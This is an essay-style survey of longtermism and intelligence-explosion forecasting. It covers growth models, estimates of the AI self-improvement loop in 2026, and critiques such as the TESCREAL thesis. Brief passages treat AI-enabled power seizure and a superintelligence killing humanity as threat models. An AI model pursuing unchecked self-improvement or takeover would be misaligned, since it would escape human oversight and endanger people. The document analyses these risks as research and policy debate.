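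MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a low figure by arguing that a single moral mistake could cost most of the value. A rich and peaceful society might own billions of conscious programs and treat them as equipment, much as past societies accepted slavery. Moderate failures also compound if a future's value is the product of several factors. A civilisation that does half as well as it could on each of five factors achieves 1/32 of the possible value, or about 3%. Someone who thinks the benefits of a good life or a large population soon level off will reject the multiplication and consider most comfortable futures nearly as good as the best.

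Bostrom's Maxipok rule works best if all okay outcomes are about equally good, which MacAskill and Moorhouse deny. They also question whether people with more time and knowledge would agree on what is best, as Yudkowsky had hoped in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. They see more hope in bargaining. If one group cares mainly about life on Earth and another about distant galaxies, both could get most of what they want, although a group that makes threats could ruin the bargain.

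The case for acting now depends on some improvements lasting more than a few centuries. MacAskill therefore argues that AGI could make some arrangements permanent within the lifetimes of people alive today, partly because institutions run by AGI would not need human successors. His proposals include preventing anyone from using AI to seize power, deciding what character and values AI systems should have, working out what rights they might deserve, and agreeing on rules for space before anyone can claim it. They are urgent mainly if AGI, and the lock-in it might allow, arrives soon. In 2020 he had doubted that the present was special enough to justify spending money that could be invested for later use.

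## The intelligence explosion in research and public debate, 2018 to 2026

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In 2025 MacAskill considered AGI urgent because of the same feedback loop, but by then economists and researchers close to effective altruism were treating the loop's strength as an empirical question.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had asked for this kind of work. He wanted to know how much thinking power an AI would gain by using what it already had to improve itself. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same multiplication would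 have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second, too fast for Fermi to watch his instruments and then shut it down. When machines improve machines, the speed likewise depends on the delays between rounds of improvement as well as on how much each round adds to the next.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, which is slow only in comparison with Yudkowsky's hard takeoff. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site, Christiano expected a slow takeoff and still thought an intelligence explosion very likely. The site also says that AI alignment researchers now seldom use the word "singularity".

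### Roodman's curve

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economic history made growth like this plausible. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, this rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion. He fitted a model of hyperbolic growth with random shocks to allow for events like the Black Death. In the model, output most likely becomes infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about one in 10<sup>69</sup>.

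That tiny probability depends on the model being correct, and Roodman found signs that it isn't. For each date, he fitted the model to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of his simulations, and it was also unusually high in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990 it has been lower than the model predicts. His best-fitting curve implies growth of about 6% a year in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026, but the world economy has been growing by about 3%.

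Roodman used a toy economy to show why growth might accelerate. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, all four stocks grow by the amount of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. Output therefore goes from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764. If technology never improves, output goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

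He did not expect infinite output. New inventions take time to spread, so a real economy moves in steps and could become enormous without reaching infinity. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion ended in collapse. He concluded that the human economy is unstable over long periods, and that AI was the most plausible cause of another explosion.

### Could machines restart the old loop?

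Population stopped following the curve of 1960 because birth rates fell, which also explains why economic growth stopped accelerating. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the change to about 1880. AI systems that could replace human workers would restart the old feedback loop between people and ideas, because a richer economy could build more of these systems.

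Davidson asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 30% a year, fast enough to double in less than three years, at some time before 2100. The economists in the best survey he could find all thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. However, they had been shown growth figures only for the twentieth century, and the survey did not mention AI.

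One objection was that growth of 30% a year is far outside anything on record. Davidson replied that people could have said the same before earlier increases. Growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. These increases show that past rates are a poor guide to how fast growth can get, but they give no reason to expect the next jump at any particular time.

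Davidson took more seriously the objection that a few essential tasks might resist automation. If people still have to do a tenth of the work on a project, and machines do the rest instantly, the project gets done only ten times as fast. He thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%. He put the probability of explosive growth at more than a third if robots could do any job more cheaply than people, and at more than 10% overall. He also thought a long stagnation highly plausible, since the number of researchers will grow more slowly as populations stop growing.

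Karnofsky drew on this research in a series of essays in 2021, which argued that the 21st century could be the most important in history. He estimated a chance of more than 10% that AI powerful enough to transform the world would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it arrived, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and in that case at least a 50% chance that whoever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these last two figures by the two-thirds chance of such AI this century gives an overall chance of at least one in six.

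Karnofsky's estimate is far above the starting probability MacAskill had proposed a year before. Karnofsky reached it by forecasting when a technology would arrive, while MacAskill began by asking how likely anyone is to live at a turning point. Most of the difference therefore depends on how much people trust forecasts about AI.

### When a software loop accelerates

Growth models of the whole economy include factories, farms and shops. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff needed only a program that improves programs. Economists can describe this with a standard model of invention. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* halves the computing power needed for a given result, and let *I* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

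d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1 − *b*</sup> × *I*<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *k* measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *I* with *A* gives

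d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1 − *b* + *k*</sup>

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *A*<sup>*k* − *b*</sup>

The growth rate rises with *A* only if *k* is greater than *b*. This is the hyperbolic equation again, with *k* − *b* in place of *e*. If *k* equals *b*, growth is exponential, and if *k* is smaller, progress slows even though machines do all the work.

The ratio *k*/*b* is also the number of times software efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. In the table below, *k* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

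| *k*/*b* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.9 times as long | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.6 times as long | 15 months |

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, cites two sets of estimates of the ratio. Davidson and Thomas Houlden put it at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Estimates from the research group Epoch AI run from 0.8 to 3.5 in different areas of software. The central figure of 1.2 favours acceleration, but the range around it includes outcomes from an explosion to a standstill.

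### Three explosions

A software feedback loop that is too weak to accelerate on its own could still do so if hardware also improves. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore distinguish three possible explosions, each adding a loop to the one before. Their percentages assume that AI already does the relevant work and that nothing like regulation or war interferes.

| Explosion | What AI improves | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain before physical limits |
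|---|---|---|---|
| Software | programs and training methods | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup> times |
| AI-technology | software and chip designs | 75% | 10<sup>18</sup> times |
| Full-stack | software, chip designs and the number of chips | 90% | 10<sup>23</sup> times |

The paper measures the gains in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with software efficiency. In recent years, a thousandfold gain in effective compute has improved models about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's language models. A software explosion that reached its limit would equal about four such steps. The paper calls these numbers very rough.

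They are most confident about the full-stack explosion because robots that can build everything they need, including more robots, double their output whenever they double in number. Any improvement in the robots' design then makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. But a new chip factory takes years to build, so this explosion would start slowly. The three call Bostrom's takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely because training a leading AI model takes about three months and the supply of computing is limited.

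The type of explosion also affects who gains power. A software explosion needs only chips that already exist, so a single American company might pull far ahead. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and factories in many countries, and might favour places like China that can build industry quickly. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky in effect predicted a software explosion, and Hanson predicted something closer to a full-stack one.

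Economic growth can strengthen the loops further, because richer companies and countries spend more on research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using recent trends in AI. When AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, their model reached a singularity within six years. In their model, bottlenecks did not change the result as long as automation spread fast enough. In his 2021 report, Davidson had also treated explosive growth as dependent on fast and wide-ranging automation, and had largely left it to other research to estimate when AI capable of this might arrive.

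### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that people should prepare even if the software loop is weak. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimated that the total thinking done by AI systems was growing more than 500 times as fast, because of more chips, better training and more efficient programs. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will therefore start to grow at roughly the AI rate. They thought this could bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

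If the last hundred years of inventions and crises had been squeezed into ten, governments would have had about 31 hours to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days. Machines might speed up invention, but elections, treaties and court cases would take as long as before unless people changed how these work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse listed decisions that might come up in such a decade, including how to stop new weapons of mass destruction and the questions about space and digital minds that *Better Futures* later took up. Many longtermists had hoped to leave such questions to a well-aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that some will need answers before it exists. For instance, if a small group uses early AGI to seize power, later and wiser AI systems may have no chance to change that.

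This argument rests on weaker assumptions than Good's, because it still works if each improvement in software is harder than the last, provided companies keep adding chips. But it relies on research effort turning into technology at a fairly steady rate, and more researchers can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

### Thorstad's case against the hypothesis

Thorstad had already used a model of existential risk to challenge claims of astronomical value. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he disputed the forecast that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thought this forecast needed very strong evidence because the growth would have to be both extremely fast and long-lasting, and he argued that Chalmers and Bostrom had not supplied that evidence.

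Much of his evidence came from studies of research itself. Economists have found that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. If even computer chips, one of technology's great successes, needed ever more people to improve at the same rate, we might expect the same of AI.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ideas can get harder to find without preventing an explosion. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of output. *Three types of intelligence explosion* gives the same figure for computing power per dollar. In the model above, that is a ratio of 5, well over the threshold of 1. Chip progress did not explode, because better chips did not produce more chip designers.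 The ratio would be lower if it counted only thinking, not laboratories and equipment, and progress may slow as chips approach physical limits.

Thorstad's better argument was that exponential growth in computing may produce only linear growth in intelligence, which is close to the half-serious law that Vinge had proposed in 2003. Computers became exponentially faster over several decades, but chess programs and weather forecasts improved at a roughly steady rate. If intelligence behaves like this, a machine with a thousand times the computing power might be only somewhat better at research.

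Thorstad's opponents can reply that a steady rise in a test score may come with large changes in what a system is useful for. A chess program that goes from slightly worse than the world champion to slightly better has gained as many points as it did in many earlier years, but now no human can beat it. The loop depends on how much each further improvement adds to research, which neither chess ratings nor his other examples measure.

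### Chips and experiments

Thorstad also warned that the slowest step in a process can hold back the rest. In AI research, the most likely bottleneck is computing power. Researchers learn what works mainly by training models and testing them, so a million AI researchers with only enough chips for a thousand would spend most of their time waiting. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of models it released.

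Nobody knows how serious this is. If good judgement can replace experiments, better researchers will get more from the same chips by running only the most informative tests. If it can't, the loop slows to the speed at which companies buy hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing was inconclusive.

Some software improvements may also work only at a large scale. Suppose a new training method brings no benefit until a company has ten times as many chips. Even if AI researchers discovered it tomorrow, the company would still have to wait for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the record of past progress shows a clear bias toward improvements that depend on scale, which would make the software loop weaker than historical figures suggest.

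AI may also be good at improving some parts of the process and bad at others. If two necessary steps each take half the computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total computing needed falls by only about half. Progress would surge and then stall until someone improved the other step. The economists call this a growth spurt. They also think an acceleration in the near future is more likely to be limited to work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than to be broad. The rest of the economy might not speed up much for a while.

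Time can be a bottleneck too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by the economist Phil Trammell for Epoch AI, whose title includes the words "parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity". A thousand researchers can run a thousand experiments at once, but not if the design of each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

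### The strength of the loop in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were using AI heavily in their own research. According to the news article *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement"), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it previewed its programming tool Claude Code. Lines of code per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. An OpenAI chart, reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), shows that the company's typical researcher used almost no AI in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day by late August.

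These figures measure how much the researchers use AI, but a company can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement by comparing its choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 64% of the time. The test covered only single decisions, and running a project for months is harder.

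Cunningham and colleagues used data like these to estimate whether the loop can already sustain an acceleration. The model above assumes that AI does all the research and that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. In reality people still do much of the work, so the economists split the loop into three parts:

1. **Return on research.** Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, and so did research effort. The ratio of the two growth rates, which plays the part of *k*/*b*, is therefore about 1.
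2. **Capability.** Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. Multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points.
3. **Help with research.** This is the extra research effort that a company gets when its models improve by one point. Nobody has measured it well.

An acceleration sustains itself when the product of the three numbers is more than 1. If the first two are 1 and 6.5, the third must be at least 0.15, meaning each point has to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

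For comparison, staff at Anthropic estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop was too weak by this measure. The true figure is probably lower, because the economists think the staff overestimated their gains and because research needs more than researchers' work.

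At 9% per point, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, roughly half of what the simple model assumes. But the conclusion depends heavily on the return on research. If the return were 1.8 instead of 1, 9% per point would be enough to pass the threshold, and 1.8 is well inside the range that Davidson and Houlden gave. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which the models were becoming more useful, so a company could pass the threshold and not find out until later.

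In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, two of the economists wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They examined several possible bottlenecks and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They also avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people use it for any help that AI gives to AI research and others only for a process that needs no humans. Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 that people also used "the Singularity" to mean different things.

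In a METR study of August 2025, experts put the chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029 at 20%, and people with a strong forecasting record put it at 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Such a system would be almost exactly the machine that Good thought would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion. Clark's forecast is compatible with those in the study, because full automation can still lead to slow progress if the returns are low.

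### The old dates

Some of the early forecasts have now expired, and others have only a few years left.

| Forecaster | What he expected | When | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1962) | an ultraintelligent machine | 1978 | missed |
| Vinge (1993) | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | open |
| Yudkowsky (1996) | the Singularity, by extending a curve | 2021 | missed |
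| Yudkowsky (1999) | a self-improving AI, as a target | 2005 to 2010 | missed |
| Bostrom (1998, 2008) | superintelligence, with a chance below 50% | by 2033 | open |
| Kurzweil (2005) | a machine that passes the Turing test | 2029 | arguably early |
| Kurzweil (2005) | the Singularity | 2045 | open |

The failed predictions came from the forecasters who gave the earliest dates, and the dates still to come look more plausible than they did ten years ago. This is partly luck, because Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom all relied on estimates of when hardware would match the brain, and the software did not come from where they expected. The hardware forecasts were still useful, because training large networks became practical only when computing was cheap enough.

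Events have also happened in a different order from the one most of them imagined. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to start as a poor programmer and reach superintelligence by rewriting itself, perhaps before the public noticed. Instead, companies sold their models to millions of people and used them for their own research long before the models could do that research alone. People have therefore had years to study systems as they approach human-level research ability, as Vinge hoped they would in a soft takeoff. This gradual start doesn't settle how fast the later stages will be, since a hyperbolic curve also starts slowly.

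### A gentle singularity, or a slower one

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He used the vocabulary of the 1990s to describe something much less frightening, a Singularity that happens bit by bit because people soon take each new wonder for granted. He also predicted that systems would produce new insights in 2026 and that robots would do useful work in 2027, the kind of prediction that Vinge's event horizon was supposed to make impossible.

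Altman thought that AI's help with AI research was an early form of self-improvement, and he welcomed it. A gentle curve is plausible if the loop stays below the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, but Altman offered little reason to expect that it would. According to the economists, engineers would have less time to make each new system safe above that threshold, and laws would fall further behind. A company with a small technical lead might also come to have far greater capabilities than any rival or government.

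Others concluded that the loop should be restrained. A public statement of October 2025, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should coordinate to control its speed, and Altman said he agreed. Amodei did not ask for the kind of halt Yudkowsky and Soares wanted, but his company was among those with the most to gain from the race.

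Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any attempt to hold back. Whether he was right depends partly on the type of explosion. Governments can see chip factories and power stations, and local opposition already stops some construction. Cunningham and colleagues quote figures showing that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. If progress depends on more chips, small obstacles like these will slow it. A software explosion could take place inside existing data centres, so an agreement to prevent one would have to cover how companies use their chips as well as how many they own.

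## The dispute over longtermism's ancestry

Some critics place Altman, who wants to build superintelligence, in the same tradition as Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop everyone from building it. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named this tradition "TESCREAL", after the initials of seven movements. They published their full argument, "The TESCREAL bundle", in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argue that longtermism and the other six movements grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and that these movements' beliefs drive companies to build AGI.

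### Seven movements

The dates and people in this table come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a website that explains the paper to general readers.

| Movement | Central idea | Beginning | People listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | Julian Huxley, David Pearce, Bostrom, More |
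| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit | 1988 | More, Bell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will transform history | 1991 | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Posthumans should spread through the universe and remake it | 2010 | Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | 2009 | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Tallinn, Thiel, Vitalik Buterin |
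| Effective altruism | People should work out how to do the most good | 2011 | MacAskill, Ord, Bostrom, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key priority | late 2010s | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, Greaves, Elon Musk |

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres studied the writings of leading figures, investigative reports on funding, and histories of eugenics. They concluded that the movements descend from eugenics and share a belief that either utopia or apocalypse is coming, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry. They accept that many people who work on AGI hold none of these beliefs, but think the beliefs still drive the race to build it. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits,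 but considers the ideology just as important.

Other critics have taken up the thesis. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that fear of an AI apocalypse has encouraged members of these movements to build AGI first, and that their idea of the humanity they hope to save excludes Black people. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports a related charge, that wealthy people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to affect them. This might explain why some people chose the subject, but extinction would also kill the poor.

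Gebru and Torres also argue, in an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that engineers can test a system with a specific job but cannot properly test AGI, because nobody has defined what it is for. Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it produced authoritative-sounding nonsense. A reader could accept this argument without accepting their claims about eugenics. A developer might reply that examiners test people for general jobs by sampling what they can do, although a sample is more likely to miss failures than a test of one defined task.

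### Shared people and money

The movements do share people. The table's 26 entries contain only 18 different names, five of which appear more than once. Bostrom is the only person in the table who connects the movements of the 1990s with effective altruism and longtermism. Without him, effective altruism and longtermism would form one group, cosmism a second, and the other four movements a third. The table understates the overlap, since it omits Tallinn's part in founding a centre on existential risk at Cambridge and Goertzel's time among the Extropians. But the links still depend on a few very active people, which is weaker evidence of a single movement than a large shared membership would be.

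The shared funding is also real. Globaia lists more than $1.6 million from Thiel to the Singularity Institute, and $30 million from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI. Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year. Other entries are less reliable. The site presents Thiel's money as part of the institute's founding in 2000, but Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for that. It also lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, although the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

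The early grants were small compared with later commercial investment. Microsoft's reported $10 billion stake in OpenAI is more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Early money can matter more than its size suggests, because a company has to survive its first years before it can attract large investors. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and investors can want a share in such systems without holding any theory about posthumans.

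Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, makes a stronger claim than Gebru and Torres, calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that its leaders and funders deliberately presented transhumanism as an extension of foreign aid. Ord wrote a paper with Bostrom in 2006 that defended improving human intelligence, three years before he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can. This shows he was interested in both subjects, but he published the paper openly in a leading journal, so it is poor evidence that he was hiding anything.

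### Who belongs to the bundle?

Torres defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same Truthdig article: as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and as anyone with a link to more than one. An effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and cares about people in the year 3000 meets the second definition, even if they don't expect superintelligence or want posthumans.

Many critics object that the TESCREAL label merges people who disagree. Ozy Brennan's definitions in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* show how different the seven movements are. Singularitarianism is a forecast, Rationalism is a community and longtermism is a claim about ethics. The *TESCREAL* page on Kris Yotam's wiki collects further replies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, although the acronym implies they are his allies. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called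 the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that ignores contradictions between the movements. They are right about the contradictions, but "conspiracy theory" is an unfair description of the basic overlap, since most of the evidence is published opinions and known donations.

*Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym* presents the defence that all TESCREALists hope for much the same future, a posthuman paradise among the stars that superintelligence makes possible. An objector asks why they shouldn't be called posthumanists, though according to the discussion, academics already use that word for something else. The larger difficulty is that people who want a race and people who want a halt share this hope, so it can't by itself explain why companies are racing. It may explain why both sides think so much depends on the result.

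### The evidence about eugenics

Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who coined the word in 1883. It led to forced sterilisations, which continued in California until 1979. The second began in the 1990s, when advances in genetics made it conceivable to improve people within one generation. Its supporters want parents rather than the state to make the choices, and philosophers call this liberal eugenics.

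Huxley is the main link between eugenics and transhumanism. He was a biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. But he died in 1975, thirteen years before the Extropians started their magazine, so the shared word alone does not show that they got their ideas from him.

The similar aims are better evidence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses raising human intelligence by selecting among embryos, and Galton also wanted to breed more intelligent people. Defenders answer that eugenics was monstrous because it was compulsory. This difference is important, but parents who all choose for the same trait could still strengthen the idea that some people are worth more than others.

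Torres also cites a passage from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, about the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will have more children until humanity becomes "less brainy but more fertile". Torres leaves out what follows, where Bostrom says that intelligence test scores had been rising and that human evolution was too slow to matter before other developments made the question irrelevant. Bostrom included the idea in a list of dangers but did not treat it as a serious one.

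The evidence about attitudes is harder to dismiss. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians' list an email that contained a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent. According to Truthdig, he later apologised for the slur but did not withdraw the claim. In his January 2023 apology, he repudiated the whole email and said it had not reflected his views even when he wrote it, but he left it to others to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups.

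Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring people partly by IQ. As Globaia quotes her, someone with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only people above 120 could earn them. People who worked on poverty or climate change also scored low, and those who worked on AI scored highest. This is good evidence from inside effective altruism that some organisers ranked people by intelligence, but it doesn't show that the case for longtermism came from eugenics. Neither MacAskill's three claims nor the arguments of Parfit and Singer behind them mention heredity or intelligence.

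### Does an idea's origin matter?

*Against TESCREALISM* objects that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with bad ones. The descent might be real and still prove nothing. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which medical researchers use every day. The scholar Anita Say Chan traces a different line of descent in *Predatory Data*, which Data & Society describes as linking the prediction techniques of past eugenicists with today's "big data" systems. If so much of modern science and industry has roots in eugenics, we can't use that ancestry to show what is wrong with AGI in particular.

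A belief's origins matter more when people have to take it on trust. Ord's one-in-ten estimate of the risk from AI is a personal judgement, and readers may find it more convincing if other experts agree. But how much that agreement is worth depends on how the experts came to agree. Suppose five experts each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority will be right 84% of the time if they judge independently, but only 70% of the time if four of them adopted the fifth's opinion.

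### How the AI safety field grew

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in 2024. An epistemic culture is the habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. The paper traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and examines four ways these ideas spread: careers advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

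For example, a student might read careers advice that recommends AI safety, join a forum to learn about it, win an essay prize and then get a job. At each step, the people judging the student's work may share the assumptions behind the original advice. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, wrote in a notice of an earlier talk by Ahmed that members of this community have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting voice in debates about AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that these researchers built their own institutions outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

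A study like this can show how ideas travelled and which habits kept them in circulation. It can't show that the community is unusually closed, because Ahmed and her colleagues did not examine parallel communities in the same depth. Economists, for example, also learn from one another, judge one another's papers and award one another prizes. Nor can the study show how much AI policy would have differed without these people, or whether their fears are correct, since a prize competition shows what its funders wanted to encourage but not whether the winning essay is right.

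*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) searched the literature on a neighbouring subject, whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. "Transhumanism" appeared in 15 works (5.6%) and "effective altruism" in seven (2.6%). But a movement can influence a work that doesn't name it. The same study found that six of the seven references in a 2011 essay by the researcher Brian Tomasik were to people associated with the two movements.

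Funding for AI safety has also become more varied. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, AI safety was once "a one-donor field", but government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and investors have since put about $268 million into safety companies. The field now depends less on longtermist donors, but its researchers may not have changed their minds, since a government institute can hire someone whom a longtermist charity trained.

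### The comparison with religion

The comparison with religion is older than the acronym. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Brin placed the Singularity in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. People had earlier put similar faith in Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies, often with some contempt for the society around them. Brin then said he believed a singularity was very likely because the alternative was too awful to accept, which is a reason to hope for one rather than to expect it.

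In the same debate, the writer Damien Broderick reported a warning from Sandberg, who distinguished three versions of the Singularity. In the first, people become more than human. In the second, progress reaches its fastest point and begins to slow down. In the third, the future becomes too strange to predict. Sandberg thought the first was the most dangerous, because believers could treat it as destiny and feel helpless. They might also end a discussion by saying that nobody can predict the world after the Singularity, much as a religious person might appeal to the will of God.

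In 2007 Yudkowsky used the name "Apocalyptism" for the version of the Singularity that newspaper readers dismissed as "geek religion". He had reason to complain, because laughing at the idea's resemblance to religion doesn't show a mistake in Good's reasoning. The resemblance can still be a reason to look for wishful thinking.

The religion scholar Robert Geraci examined the resemblance in a 2008 article and in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). An essay from the Social Science Research Council draws on the article to describe the paradise that Moravec and Kurzweil imagined, in which machines improve humanity and the world. In stories of this kind, technology frees the mind from the mortal body, and upheaval comes before a new Eden. Many Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world have the same structure. In Truthdig, Torres extends the comparison, likening the freezing of the dead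 for later revival to resurrection, and AGI to either a god or a demon.

Kurzweil fits this pattern well, since he expects people to overcome death and thinks the course of technology makes this nearly inevitable. Yudkowsky's recent view fits it badly, because in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a superintelligence kills believers and doubters alike, and no paradise follows. Unlike most religious promises, the forecasts also have dates that people can check. Moravec's postponement of human-level AI to 2040 could be an honest response to new evidence or the usual reaction to a failed prophecy, and we can tell which only from his reasons.

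In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argues that technology leaders offer a kind of salvation, in which machines solve every problem and growth never has to end. He also attacks the science behind these promises, arguing, for example, that settling Mars is far harder than its supporters admit. These objections are more useful than the comparison to salvation because they give reasons to think the promises are false.

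### Relatives who want different things

Kurzweil's ideas are related to longtermism, but its main argument does not come from him. He shares its cosmic ambitions, and Truthdig quotes his hope that intelligence will transform the "dumb" matter of the universe. But he also wants people alive today, including himself, to live long enough to benefit, which can lead to complete disagreement about how quickly to pursue those ambitions. Each year of delay means that some of these people will die too soon, whereas in Bostrom's 2003 calculation a year's delay is almost negligible compared with the risk of extinction.

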